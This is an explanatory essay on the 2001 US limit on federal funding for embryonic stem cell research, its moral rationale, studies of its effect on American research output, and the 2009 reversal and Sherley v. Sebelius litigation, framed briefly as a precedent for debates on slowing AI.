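# US limits on federal funding of embryonic stem cell research, and what they show about slowing AI

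## Embryonic stem cells and the federal funding rule of August 2001

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the US government would fund research on human embryonic stem cells only if it used cell lines that already existed. The rule applied only to federal grants, so researchers with other funding could continue, subject to state law. President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in 2009. People who debate whether governments could slow research on artificial intelligence now cite the episode as a precedent. The strength of the comparison depends a good deal on what the rule required and what Bush intended.

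### The cells and the embryo

Human embryonic stem cells (hESCs) come from an embryo about five days old. At that age it is a blastocyst, a hollow ball of about 140 cells (Devitt, 1998, *Wisconsin scientists culture elusive embryonic stem cells*). The stem cells inside it are pluripotent, meaning they can become any of the body's specialised cell types, and they can divide in a dish for many generations without losing that ability. A cell line is a population of these cells, grown from one embryo, that laboratories can freeze, split and share indefinitely.

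Derivation is the making of a new stem cell line. A technician removes the embryo's inner cell mass, the cluster of cells that would have formed the body. The President's Council on Bioethics, an advisory panel that Bush set up in 2001, wrote in its *White Paper* (2005) that the process "necessarily destroys the embryos". Once a line exists, however, researchers can use it in any number of experiments without destroying another embryo. Much of the legal argument depended on this difference between making a line and using one.

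Researchers mainly hoped to replace the dopamine-producing neurons lost in Parkinson's disease, the insulin-producing cells lost in diabetes, and the heart muscle lost after a heart attack. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) said that about 128 million Americans had diseases that such therapies might treat. James Thomson, the University of Wisconsin biologist who first derived the cells, expected drug screening to come sooner, and Devitt wrote in 1998 that treatments were perhaps more than a decade away. Adult stem cells already had medical uses, but nobody had shown in culture that any of them were pluripotent.

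### The moral dispute

In his *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research*, Bush (2001) reduced the dispute to two questions. The first was whether frozen embryos are human life that deserves protection. The second was whether researchers should use the embryos to save other people if the embryos will be destroyed anyway.

The case for protecting the embryo is that every adult was once a similar cluster of cells, and development from that point is gradual, with no obvious moment at which a being without rights becomes one that has them. Many critics of the research therefore held that the embryo has at least the right not to be killed for research, as The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates* puts it. Someone unsure of the embryo's status may still support the same policy, because they think doubt about a human life calls for restraint. On this view, the fact that an embryo is going to die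 anyway doesn't justify using it for research, just as doctors may not experiment on dying patients without their consent, however much others would gain.

People could grant the embryo some moral weight and still support the research. In 1994 a panel at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, concluded that the early embryo "warrants serious moral consideration" but lacks the moral status of infants and children. If that is right, patients' needs can outweigh the embryo's claim to protection. Supporters also pointed out that refusing a donated embryo for research would rarely save it. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), the joining of egg and sperm outside the body, usually produces more embryos than doctors implant, and clinics keep hundreds of thousands of them frozen. A few couples adopt one, but clinics discard many others.

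This second argument is strongest against people who accept IVF as it is practised, and weaker against those who object to both IVF and the research. The columnist Ramesh Ponnuru observed in the Los Angeles Times' *His Stem-Cell Moderation Hurts Bush* that Bush neither outlawed the research nor made fertility clinics stop destroying embryos, though outlawing the research would seem the obvious step for someone who thought embryos were human beings. Better evidence about cures could not settle the matter either, because medical promise can sway only people who already think an embryo's claim can be outweighed. The public was split, and polls cited in *Identification and isolation of embryonic stem cells in reproductive endocrinology* found that 43% of Americans in 2002 and 52% in 2004 thought the research mattered more than avoiding the destruction of embryos.

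### Federal policy before 2001

For two decades before anyone derived an hESC line, the federal government did not fund human embryo research, partly because of an administrative accident. After the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in 1973, some members of Congress feared that scientists would experiment on aborted fetuses, and in 1974 Congress suspended funding for most clinical research on living fetuses. The suspension ended a year later. The health department then required an Ethics Advisory Board to review IVF research proposals. In 1979 the board found research on embryos up to fourteen days old ethically acceptable under certain conditions, but would not advise on whether the government should fund it, and the department decided not to. The board's charter expired in 1980. As the President's Council on Bioethics' *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (2004) recounts, nobody replaced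 the board, but the rule that it must review proposals stayed in force, so no proposal could be funded.

Congress dropped the review requirement in 1993. The NIH panel of 1994 then recommended funding some embryo research, and President Bill Clinton accepted most of its advice but refused to fund the creation of embryos for research. Republicans won both houses of Congress that autumn. In 1995, before NIH had approved any proposals, Congress attached a rider to the health department's budget, which it has kept renewing. The rider, called the Dickey-Wicker Amendment after Representatives Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, bars federal but not private funding for creating human embryos for research and for "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed", discarded or knowingly put at greater risk than the law allows for fetuses in the womb.

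Thomson therefore worked without federal funds. Geron, a California biotechnology company, paid for much of the research. Couples who had finished fertility treatment donated the embryos. In November 1998 Thomson's team reported five independent cell lines. The university's patent foundation applied for a patent, and Geron held a licence to develop the technology.

NIH now had to decide whether its grantees could study cells that they had not been allowed to derive. Harriet Rabb, the chief lawyer at the Department of Health and Human Services, concluded in the department's *Federal Funding for Research Involving Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (1999) that they could. The amendment defines an embryo as an organism, and Rabb reasoned that a stem cell is not an organism because it cannot carry out all the functions of life and would not develop into a human being even in a uterus. Under her reading,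 the amendment still barred federal funding for deriving the cells, but scientists could use federal grants to study cells from privately funded laboratories.

Both supporters and opponents of funding criticized the separation of derivation from use. Dickey and seventy other members of Congress protested in writing, and critics argued that grants for using new lines would reward whoever destroyed the embryos. Clinton's own bioethics commission also rejected the idea that derivation and use can be neatly separated, according to The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding*, but it recommended that Congress make an exception so that the government could fund both.

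NIH went ahead on Rabb's reading. Its *National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Research Using Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (2000) took effect on 25 August 2000, after about 50,000 public comments. Grantees could use lines that others had derived without federal funds from frozen embryos no longer needed for fertility treatment. Donors had to give informed consent and could not receive any inducement, and the fertility doctor could not also be the stem cell researcher. The guidelines set no cut-off date, so lines derived later could also qualify. NIH had made no grants under the guidelines when Bush took office in January 2001 and put the guidelines on hold.

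### The rule of 9 August 2001

Bush kept most of the Clinton conditions and added a cutoff date. Under NIH's *Notice of Criteria for Federal Funding of Research* (2001), a line qualified for federal funding only if its derivation had begun before 9:00 p.m. Eastern time on 9 August 2001, about when Bush began to speak. The embryo had to have been created for fertility treatment and no longer be needed for it, and the donors had to have given informed consent without financial inducement. NIH set up a registry of lines whose owners had signed an assurance that the lines met these conditions, and every grant application had to name a line from the registry. Federal money also could not pay for creating embryos for research or for human cloning.

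The White House stated that the decision concerned only federal funds. A company or university with private money could still derive new lines, and from spring 2002 it could do so in the same laboratory as federally funded work if it kept the accounts separate. The President's Council on Bioethics acknowledged that keeping them separate could be extremely difficult. Opponents nonetheless called the rule a ban, as Senator John Kerry did repeatedly in a radio address during his 2004 campaign against Bush. The New Atlantis, which was sympathetic to the policy, objected that the government permits many activities it does not fund.

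The rule also allowed federal funding of hESC research for the first time, according to *Stem Cell Research*, a report for Congress (Williams 2005). No federal agency had paid for such research before. NIH spent about $10.7 million on it in fiscal year 2002, compared with more than $170 million on human adult stem cells. The New Atlantis puts NIH's total spending on embryonic stem cells over the life of the policy at $294 million.

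### Lines announced and lines delivered

Bush told the country that more than 60 lines existed. This surprised almost everyone in the field, where the best estimates had been 10 to 20. On 27 August, NIH (2001) reported 64 lines from ten laboratories in five countries. It later raised the count to 78, but federally funded scientists could obtain far fewer.

| Date | Eligible | Obtainable | Source |
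|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2002 | not given | 1 | President's Council on Bioethics |
| Autumn 2003 | 78 | 12 | President's Council on Bioethics |
| July 2005 | 78 | 22 | Williams |
| Late in the policy | 78 | 21 | NIH |

The two columns count different things. NIH had asked laboratories how many embryos they had successfully taken stem cells from, and at the time scientists had no agreed standard for what counted as a line. Some of these "lines" were a few frozen vials. NIH warned in August 2001 that some might not be immediately available, but many scientists took the registry for a catalogue of available lines. James Battey, who led NIH's stem cell task force, later conceded that listing them all "probably was misleading" (Agres, *Coming clean on stem cells*).

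An unpublished NIH analysis from 2004 accounted for all 78. According to California Healthline's *Fewer Stem Cell Lines Available for Federally Funded Research Than Expected*, 17 had failed to grow or been withdrawn, 31 belonged to foreign laboratories with no interest in shipping them to the United States, seven duplicated other lines, eight were not ready, and 15 were available. In NIH's final table, all nine derivations at the San Diego company CyThera and all six at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm had failed to expand. Even when cells grew, the owner and recipient had to agree on payment and patent rights. The scientific and legal steps together tended to take at least a year per line.

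### A rule against complicity

The cut-off date came from Bush's attempt to resolve a moral problem. It makes little sense as science policy, since a line derived on 10 August was no worse than one derived the day before. His lawyers had concluded that funding the research might violate the spirit of the Dickey-Wicker Amendment but would not violate its letter, and Bush wanted to respect both. In a memoir passage that appears in First Things' *Bush's Embryonic Stem Cell Decision from Decision Points*, he recalls asking the bioethicist Leon Kass in July 2001 about funding only existing lines. Kass thought this ethical if Bush reaffirmed the dignity of human life and made clear that no federal funds would go to further destruction.

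The President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by Kass, later set out the reasoning more formally. Moral philosophers have long asked whether a person can benefit from a past wrong without sharing in it. One traditional answer is that they can if they take no part in the act, do nothing to encourage its repetition, and reaffirm the principle it broke. The cutoff date addressed the second condition, because a laboratory that destroyed an embryo after it could not expect federally funded customers for the cells, as it could have under the Clinton guidelines.

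Such a rule has a different test of success from one meant to slow a field. Suppose private donors had poured in money after the speech and American laboratories had derived a hundred new lines. A rule meant to reduce stem cell research would have failed, but Bush's would still have succeeded, because no federal dollar had paid for the destruction of embryos or rewarded it. How NIH carried out the policy fits this reading. The rule set no ceiling on spending, and NIH gave the owners of eligible lines just over $6 million to prepare more of them for distribution and paid to train scientists in handling the cells. The Council concluded that evidence of slower progress could not by itself refute the policy, since a critic would also have to dispute its moral aim.

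Some critics did dispute it, including some on the anti-abortion side. According to the Catholic magazine America (2001), Bush had no good answer when a reporter asked whether funding the existing lines condoned the destruction of the embryos they came from. Other opponents of embryo research valued the policy for its message. *James Thomson and the Bush ESCR Funding Policy*, published in First Things, called the policy a triumph because it "sent a loud message that the moral status of the human embryo matters". The article also welcomed "the time Bush bought" for work on adult stem cells, so at least one defender counted delay among the benefits.

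Many scientists saw the rule mainly as a hindrance. *Stem Cell Promise, Interrupted* (2007) described it as a "political straitjacket" that limited grantees to cells made with the field's crude early methods. Technicians had to separate the early colonies with glass needles, and they grew them on a layer of mouse cells, which raised the risk of rejection if doctors ever put the human cells into patients. Researchers later found ways to avoid the mouse cells, but new lines made that way were ineligible for federal funding. This complaint is stronger than the one about the number of lines. Before the decision, the Stanford stem cell scientist Irving Weissman had told the *New York Times* that nobody would object to a limit of ten to fifteen lines, and more than that eventually became available under the rule. NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, told the Council in 2003 that the real bottleneck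 was a shortage of trained people. Critics, including Geron's chief executive, Thomas Okarma, replied that the restriction and the controversy around it were part of the reason scientists stayed away.

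## Where the research went and how much was lost, 2001 to 2010

American scientists could still study newer cell lines with non-federal money. State governments and private donors provided it, and foreign governments funded work in their own countries. But much of the new American money took years to arrive, so any loss should show up mainly in the early 2000s.

### State and private money

California made the largest commitment. In 2004 its voters passed Proposition 71, which authorized $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research over ten years. A new agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, awarded the grants. Lomax, Hall and Lo (2007), in *Responsible Oversight of Human Stem Cell Research*, called the agency one of the world's largest supporters of the field. For comparison, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, put federal spending on hESC research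 in 2005 at about $24 million.

Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin also authorised funding. A few states, such as Louisiana, restricted the research instead, but these generally lacked strong records in biology. State money was slow to reach laboratories. New Jersey was the first state to fund research projects, in December 2005, and opponents of California's programme were still fighting it in court around then. States provided $250 million for hESC research in 2007, according to *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015). Even then, Furman and colleagues note, only a limited part of the money states had approved had become research grants.

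Private money helped a few institutions sooner. Geron kept paying for Thomson's work in Wisconsin. At Harvard, the biologist Douglas Melton used private money to derive a set of new lines, which scientists could not study with federal grants. Other laboratories used them anyway. By 2008 Harvard's lines featured in 12.9% of published hESC studies, as Löser, Schirm and colleagues (2010) found in *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research*. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, founded in 2004, had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Nobody has precise national figures, but Furman and colleagues think private spending roughly matched public spending in the years after 2001.

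Private money was awkward to use because most university biologists worked with staff and equipment that the federal government had helped to fund. It paid for 63% of academic research in the United States. NIH accepted separate accounts, but Harvard separated the work physically, and several of its scientists ran a second laboratory. Fred Gage, who studied brain cells at the Salk Institute in San Diego, told the reporter Dana Wilkie that he was limiting his hESC work because it took time and resources from other projects. Wilkie's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* explains that a scientist in Gage's position had to raise the money and then find new staff, equipment and supplies.

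### Work in other countries

Britain allowed scientists to derive new lines under licence from its fertility regulator, and it set up a national bank to store and distribute them. Israel, Singapore, South Korea and China also permitted derivation and supported the research. *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research* (Levine 2008) found that Israel's share of papers related to human embryonic stem cells was 6.5 times its share of papers in molecular biology and genetics generally, and that Singapore's was 8.8 times. South Korea's most famous result, Hwang Woo-suk's claim to have made lines matched to individual patients, made American scientists fear they were falling behind before it was exposed as a fraud.

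The American restriction probably encouraged some of this investment. In a Georgia Tech news release, Levine suggested that China and Singapore chose the field partly because the United States was moving so tentatively. Scientists and officials in China, India and Brazil told the researcher Dominique McMahon much the same. But several of the leading countries had permissive policies of their own, and Furman and colleagues found that few changed course sharply because of Bush's decision. Foreign governments also had much less money to spend on the field than the United States did, even under the restriction.

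By November 2009, laboratories in 24 countries had reported at least 1,071 hESC lines, but most scientists kept using a few old ones. Thomson's Wisconsin lines, which were eligible for federal money, appeared in 75% of American hESC papers, but also in 74.5% of British papers and 90% of Canadian ones, according to Löser and colleagues. British and Canadian scientists had far more freedom to choose, which suggests that the American rule was only part of the reason the old lines stayed popular, and that habit, early availability and the value of comparable results also played a part.

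### Cells made without embryos

Induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells) avoided the dispute over embryos because they are adult cells that scientists have reprogrammed to behave much like embryonic stem cells. Shinya Yamanaka's group at Kyoto University made them from mouse cells in 2006 and from human cells in 2007. Thomson's group in Wisconsin reported human iPS cells at about the same time.

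The controversy gave scientists a reason to look for a source of cells that did not require embryos, and some people credit the restriction with hastening the discovery of iPS cells. However, Yamanaka made the breakthrough in Japan, where NIH's rule did not apply, though Japan's own slow approval procedures may have played a part. Scientists also had a medical reason to want iPS cells, because a patient's body might be less likely to reject cells made from its own tissue.

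The restriction could even have slowed the work on iPS cells. Scientists needed embryonic stem cells to check whether the reprogrammed cells behaved as they should, and less experience with embryonic cells would have made this check harder. Of the 16 iPS papers that Löser and colleagues found from 2008, 14 also used embryonic stem cells or material from them. The publication studies measure how much hESC research scientists did, but they don't estimate when iPS cells would have arrived without the restriction.

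### Measuring the loss

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) gave an early warning of an American shortfall in a letter to *Nature Biotechnology*, *An international gap in human ES cell research*. They found 132 papers published by the end of 2004 that had used or derived hESCs. American output fell significantly behind foreign output from 2002 to 2004. A shortage of American newcomers did not cause the gap, since 21 of the 50 institutions that published their first hESC paper in 2004 were American.

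Foreign laboratories tend to catch up in any new field, so a gap between one country and the rest of the world does not show that a policy caused it. Later researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the restricted field with the change in a similar field that the policy did not affect.

An invented example shows how it works. Suppose American and foreign laboratories each publish 50 papers a year in two new fields. The American government then restricts funding in one field, and a few years later the numbers look like this:

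| Invented figures | US papers before | Foreign papers before | US papers after | Foreign papers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted field | 50 | 50 | 54 | 100 |
| Comparison field | 50 | 50 | 90 | 100 |

American laboratories published 54 papers for every 100 foreign ones in the restricted field, and 90 for every 100 in the comparison field. If the two fields would have developed alike without the restriction, it reduced American output in the restricted field by 40%. A simple before-and-after comparison would not show this loss, because American output in the restricted field rose slightly.

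### A sharp drop and a recovery

Furman and colleagues applied this method to citations. They took 16 important hESC papers that NIH listed in a June 2001 report and counted how many papers cited them each year until 2007. A scientist who built on early hESC work would almost certainly cite at least one of the 16, so the citations give a rough measure of follow-on research.

Furman and colleagues mainly compared hESC research with RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off individual genes. American laboratories had pioneered both fields in 1998, and both had spread abroad at similar rates before 2001. The techniques have little in common, so a scientist who gave up on hESCs was unlikely to move into RNAi and distort the comparison. The researchers also compared hESC papers with other papers published alongside them in the same journals, and with research on adult and animal stem cells.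 The table gives their estimates of how far American hESC research fell below the expected level.

| Comparison | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNAi | 51% | 59% | 29% |
| Neighbouring papers in the same journals | 37% | 46% | 23% |
| Other stem cell research | 28%, not statistically significant | 36% | no shortfall |

Over the whole period, American output of embryonic stem cell research was 35 to 40% below the level expected from a comparison with RNA interference (RNAi) research. The loss was concentrated in 2001 to 2003, and by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

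It is harder to say how much of the drop the rule caused. A project takes about six months to a year to reach publication, so a rule announced in August 2001 can explain little of that year's shortfall. Furman and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when scientists did not know whether the new president would fund the work at all. The estimate for 1999, well before the restriction, is also 36% below the expected level, though it is very imprecise because the field was small.

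Elite universities and international collaborations led the recovery. The shortfall averaged about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other American institutions. The top universities recovered almost completely after 2003. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell below the expected level only in 2001. State money cannot explain the start of the recovery, because little of it had arrived by 2004. Furman and colleagues' interviews suggest that scientists at rich universities could replace federal money fairly easily, while those who depended on NIH could not.

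### No significant loss by 2010

Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American hESC research. They counted papers instead of citations and covered a longer period. Their database contained 1,847 hESC papers, and they compared each country's share of these papers with its share of papers on RNAi and on other stem cell research.

| Share of papers | hESC, 1999–2010 | RNAi, 1998–2010 | Other stem cell research, 1999–2010 |
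|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 34% | 29% |
| Countries with constraining laws or norms | 11% | 25% | 28% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 37% | 43% |

The figures for countries with constraining laws or norms show that a large loss would have been visible in data of this kind. Ten of these countries, including Germany, France and Japan, together had less than half the share of hESC research that they had in either comparison field. Germany, for example, prohibited derivation and let scientists use only imported lines that predated a cutoff. Grouping the countries required some judgement because several changed their rules during the period, but the difference is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain.

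Within the United States, the research became concentrated in fewer places. California produced 30% of American hESC papers and Massachusetts 12%. Until about 2007, output followed similar trends in states with and without their own funding programmes. It then rose in the states that had started funding early and fell in those that never did. The timing suggests that state money affected output, although states with strong laboratories were also more likely to set up programmes.

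American scientists also worked more with colleagues abroad. Almost 30% of their hESC papers had a foreign co-author. From 2002 to 2010, they worked with partners in countries with flexible policies 3.9 times as often as with partners in those with constrained policies, compared with 1.5 times as often in the other two fields.

The total may hide a loss in one part of the field. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, separated papers on derivation from papers on medical uses and on how stem cells turn into other cell types. The American share of derivation papers fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 13.9% in 2002–2005, then rose to 27.3% in 2006–2008. These shares rest on only 2, 5 and 30 American papers, so the initial drop means little. A better comparison is with the American share of all hESC papers, which was about 30% in 2002–2005. At that rate, American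 scientists would have written about 11 of the 36 derivation papers, but they wrote five. Britain and China gained the most ground in derivation in those years. Over the whole period, 70% of American derivation papers had a foreign co-author.

The drop in derivation, which Moon and Cho blame on Bush's policy, probably reflects two restrictions. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment already barred federal money for deriving stem cell lines, and Bush's 2001 rule further discouraged derivation by barring federal money for research on new lines.

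### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies covering different periods. Only 42 of the papers in Vakili and colleagues' database appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. Even if American scientists had published twice as much in those years, their share of the total up to 2010 would hardly have changed. The American share could therefore be normal over the whole decade despite a severe early drop.

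The studies also define hESC research differently. Levine counted papers that cited Thomson's 1998 article and found that Americans had written 36% of them by 2006, compared with 47% of the equivalent RNAi papers. Löser and colleagues objected that many papers citing Thomson do not report experiments on the cells, and that many papers reporting such experiments do not cite Thomson. In *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (2012), they counted only papers that reported experiments and found that the American share was about 41% in both 2002–2006 and 2007–2011. The steady share is good evidence against a growing decline, but it cannot rule out an early loss because both periods began after the restriction.

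Löser and colleagues also doubted that RNAi was a fair comparison, because any competent molecular biology laboratory could take it up, while hESC research needed scarce cells and specially trained people. That is a good reason to expect slower growth in hESC research everywhere, but it is a weaker objection to Furman and colleagues' estimate, which also uses foreign hESC laboratories as a comparison, and those laboratories worked with the same difficult cells. A more serious problem for the estimate is that the American shortfall disappears after 2003 when hESC research is compared with other stem cell research. Furman and colleagues reply that scientists could easily move between the two fields, so the policy affected both. But if Americans had simply switched to other stem cells, this comparison would make the hESC shortfall look larger. It looks smaller, so either the policy discouraged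 American stem cell research more widely or the comparison with RNAi overstates the loss.

Most likely, American hESC research suffered a setback for two or three years and had largely recovered by the end of the decade. The size of the setback is much less certain.

### What the counts leave out

Nobody knows what share of the field Americans would have held without the restriction. Thomson's discovery gave them an early lead, and they might have kept a larger share than they had in RNAi. In iPS research, which faced few restrictions, American groups wrote 67% of the papers in 2008 and 49% in 2011. But their early lead in hESC research was narrower than Thomson's fame suggests. Only five of the 16 papers on NIH's list had an American corresponding author, compared with 34 of the 51 core RNAi papers. Their share would also have depended on what replaced Bush's rule. The Clinton guidelines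 would have let scientists use federal money for newer lines, but with no federal funding at all, they might have done less than they did under Bush.

Publications also leave out much of what companies do. Levine suggested that some American research had moved into the private sector, where scientists have less reason to publish. Huang and Jong's *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* (2014) found that American firms moved 26 new cell therapies into development in 2002 but only ten in 2005, while foreign firms went from five to 24. American firms were ahead again by 2006. Huang and Jong link the drop to the restriction, but other causes probably contributed, because more than a third of the American projects in their sample used patients' own cells, which the rule did not affect.

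The worldwide loss is even harder to estimate, because these methods compare American research with foreign research. In the invented example, suppose that 20 of the 100 foreign papers in the restricted field exist only because Americans left an opening. Without the restriction, foreign laboratories would have published 80 papers, and American laboratories, at the same ratio of 90 American papers to 100 foreign ones, would have published 72. The world total would have been 152 papers, slightly fewer than the actual 154, even though the method gives an American shortfall of 40%. The methods could also understate the worldwide loss if foreign scientists relied on American colleagues and slowed down with them, because a comparison between countries cannot detect a shared slowdown.

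## The 2009 reversal, the lawsuit and federal policy since

Congress twice voted to remove the cutoff date. The Stem Cell Research Enhancement Act would have let federal grantees use lines of any age, as long as the lines came from surplus fertility-clinic embryos whose donors had consented and received no payment. It left the Dickey-Wicker Amendment in place, so deriving new lines would still have required non-federal money. The Senate passed the bill by 63 votes to 37 in July 2006, and Bush vetoed it the next day, the first veto of his presidency. The House voted 235 to 193 to override him, short of the two-thirds it needed. Congress sent him a similar bill in June 2007, and he vetoed that too.

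On the day of the second veto, Bush issued an executive order that formalised the 2001 policy and encouraged work on pluripotent cells from other sources. Until then the policy had rested on a speech and NIH notices. Majorities in both houses had voted to overturn it but were too small to override his veto. The next president could reverse it by signing a new executive order.

### Obama's order and the new guidelines

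President Obama revoked Bush's order on 9 March 2009. The White House's *Executive Order 13505* (2009) cited "broad agreement in the scientific community" that federal funds should support the research, and Obama gave NIH 120 days to write new rules. NIH published a draft in April, received about 49,000 comments, and put the final guidelines into effect on 7 July, according to NIH (2009) and later court opinions.

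The guidelines replaced the cutoff date with conditions on the embryo's source and the donors' consent. A line qualified if the embryo was left over from fertility treatment and the donors had agreed in writing, without payment, to its use in research. For new donations, the clinic also had to explain every other option for the embryo, keep the decision to donate separate from the decision to create embryos for treatment, and ensure that refusing would not affect a patient's care.

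Older lines posed a problem because their donors had signed whatever forms clinics used at the time. Dolgin reported in *NIH loosens stem cell consent rules* that NIH added a route for lines that met the spirit of the consent rules but not their letter. A working group could examine the paperwork and recommend approval. The lines on Bush's list had to qualify for the new registry like any others. NIH approved the first lines on 2 December 2009.

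Federal money still could not pay for deriving stem cell lines, because Congress kept renewing Dickey-Wicker. NIH also refused to fund work on lines from embryos created for research, though some commenters asked it to. A laboratory therefore needed private or state money to make a line, but could then use federal grants for its work with the cells. This largely restored the Clinton approach and revived the objection that grants would reward the destruction of embryos.

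### How two scientists gained the right to sue

Opponents sued in August 2009. The plaintiffs were James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, who both worked on adult stem cells, along with an embryo adoption agency, two couples, the Christian Medical Association and embryos themselves. The defendants in the case, *Sherley v. Sebelius*, included Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary. In October Judge Royce Lamberth dismissed the case, ruling that none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court could remedy.

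On appeal, the plaintiffs defended only the two scientists' standing. The scientists argued that the guidelines would increase competition for NIH grants. The government replied that this harm was speculative. NIH's reviewers pass about half of all applications to its 24 institutes and centres, which then choose what to fund from separate budgets, so an application from Sherley might never compete with an hESC proposal.

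In *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, sided with the scientists. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that the money available was fixed in the short run and that the guidelines would certainly attract more hESC applications, so Sherley and Deisher would have to spend more time and effort to write a winning application. He counted that extra work as an injury, whether or not they ever lost a grant. The court pointed to Sherley's proposal to build a substitute for a human liver from adult stem cells, because the company he called his chief rival used embryonic ones. The scientists' challenge to the destruction of embryos could therefore go ahead only because they competed for grants.

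### The injunction of August 2010

The case returned to Lamberth on 23 August 2010, and that day he granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until a court decides the case. He concluded in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2010) that hESC research "necessarily depends upon the destruction of a human embryo" and that Dickey-Wicker plainly barred federal funding for it.

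By that reasoning, Bush's policy had also been illegal, because it funded research on cells from destroyed embryos. Government lawyers read the order as stopping new money for all hESC research, including projects begun under Bush, so for a few weeks the federal rule was stricter than the Bush rule Obama had lifted.

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Memorandum in Support of Defendants' Emergency Motion to Stay Preliminary Injunction* (2010) describes the immediate effects. Twenty-four projects at outside laboratories were due for more money by the end of September, and NIH had already spent about $64 million on them. NIH stopped reviewing new hESC applications and expected that a restart could take six to eight months. It also began to wind down hESC work in its own laboratories, where eight projects had employed about 45 people in 2009. Grantees could still spend money they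 had already received. The department wanted the order suspended, so it had reason to stress the damage, but some of the harm would have been hard to undo because cell cultures need constant care.

Lamberth refused to suspend his order, but the D.C. Circuit suspended it in September. NIH resumed processing grants after what Stanford Law School's *Are We There Yet?* (2012) calls "an uncertain few weeks", though researchers did not know whether the money would last.

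### Two readings of "research in which"

The legal question was what Congress meant by "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed". Sherley and Deisher took "research" to mean a systematic investigation with many steps. They counted deriving the cells as a step in every later study that uses them, since the cells can't be studied until they are derived, so an embryo is destroyed in every such study. NIH took "research" to mean a particular project. Under that reading, only the project that derives the line destroys an embryo, and a scientist who orders the cells years later is carrying out a different project.

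In April 2011 the D.C. Circuit appeals court lifted the injunction by two votes to one in *Sherley v. Sebelius*. Judge Ginsburg, writing for the majority, found that "research" could mean either a single project or an extended process. The court then applied *Chevron* deference, a doctrine named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. Under that doctrine, judges who found a law ambiguous had to accept the responsible agency's interpretation if it was reasonable, even if they would have chosen another.

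The majority called NIH's reading reasonable for several reasons. Congress wrote "in which" embryos "are" destroyed, rather than "for which" embryos "were" destroyed. Under the scientists' reading, a single derivation would count as happening again in each of perhaps hundreds of later projects. Congress had also renewed the amendment every year knowing that NIH funded hESC research. The scientists conceded that their reading would have outlawed Bush's policy too. This seriously weakened their case, because a House committee had written in 2001 that the amendment should not limit research that followed that policy.

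The weak point in NIH's reading was that it counted derivation itself as "research", since otherwise Dickey-Wicker would not bar federal money for it. The majority admitted that this was not the word's ordinary meaning. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson accused her colleagues of "linguistic jujitsu". She noted that the amendment bars money for the "creation" of embryos for research, while its clause on destruction bars money for "research" in which embryos are destroyed. If Congress had wanted to exclude only the act of destruction, she argued, it could have worded both clauses the same way.

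The majority also thought the injunction would do more harm than good. Adult stem cell researchers had competed with hESC researchers for grants since 2001, and it was unclear whether they would win more without the guidelines. Under the injunction, hESC researchers would certainly lose money, and some had already hired staff and bought equipment for multiyear projects.

### The end of the case

In July 2011 Lamberth ruled for the government in *Sherley v. Sebelius* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. He wrote that the higher court had settled the meaning of "research" and that he had to follow it. He described himself as a "grudging partner" in what Henderson had called jujitsu.

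The scientists appealed again, this time relying more on another part of the amendment, which bars money for research in which embryos are "knowingly subjected to risk". They argued that federal grants raise demand for new lines and so encourage people to destroy more embryos. In a 2002 opinion, Alex Azar, then the health department's chief lawyer, had found Bush's policy lawful partly because it gave no incentive to destroy more embryos, a defense that was not available for Obama's guidelines.

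The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in *Sherley v. Sebelius* in August 2012. Chief Judge David Sentelle wrote that the amendment covers harm to embryos within a research project, and that Congress had not banned research that merely creates an incentive to harm embryos elsewhere. Bush's cutoff date therefore went further than the law required. The court also excused NIH for ignoring thousands of comments that opposed all hESC funding, because NIH could not have followed their advice when Obama had ordered it to expand the research.

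All three judges upheld the guidelines, but two thought the court should never have deferred to NIH. Henderson noted that Dickey-Wicker applies to several departments and that Congress had not put NIH in charge of interpreting it. Without deference, she would have struck the guidelines down. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed about deference but would have upheld the guidelines without it, because Congress had accepted hESC funding for so long. She added that the court had let the 2011 ruling stand without endorsing all of its reasoning.

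The case ended in January 2013, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. In 2024 the Court abandoned *Chevron* deference, though it said that this did not by itself undo earlier rulings that had relied on the doctrine. A court considering the question anew would have to decide for itself which reading of Dickey-Wicker is best. Congress has also never written the policy into law, so another president could withdraw it as easily as Obama withdrew Bush's.

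### Federal policy in 2026

The 2009 guidelines outlasted Obama's presidency, and NIH kept adding lines to the registry until December 2023. On 23 January 2026, under President Donald Trump, NIH stopped reviewing new lines and gave no end date for the pause. NIH (2026) said that scientists could keep using the 503 lines it had already approved, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to disease. It asked the public where iPS cells, adult stem cells or other methods could and could not replace hESCs. The comment period closed on 24 April (NIH Office of Science Policy, *NIH Pause on New Submissions to the NIH Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, 2026).

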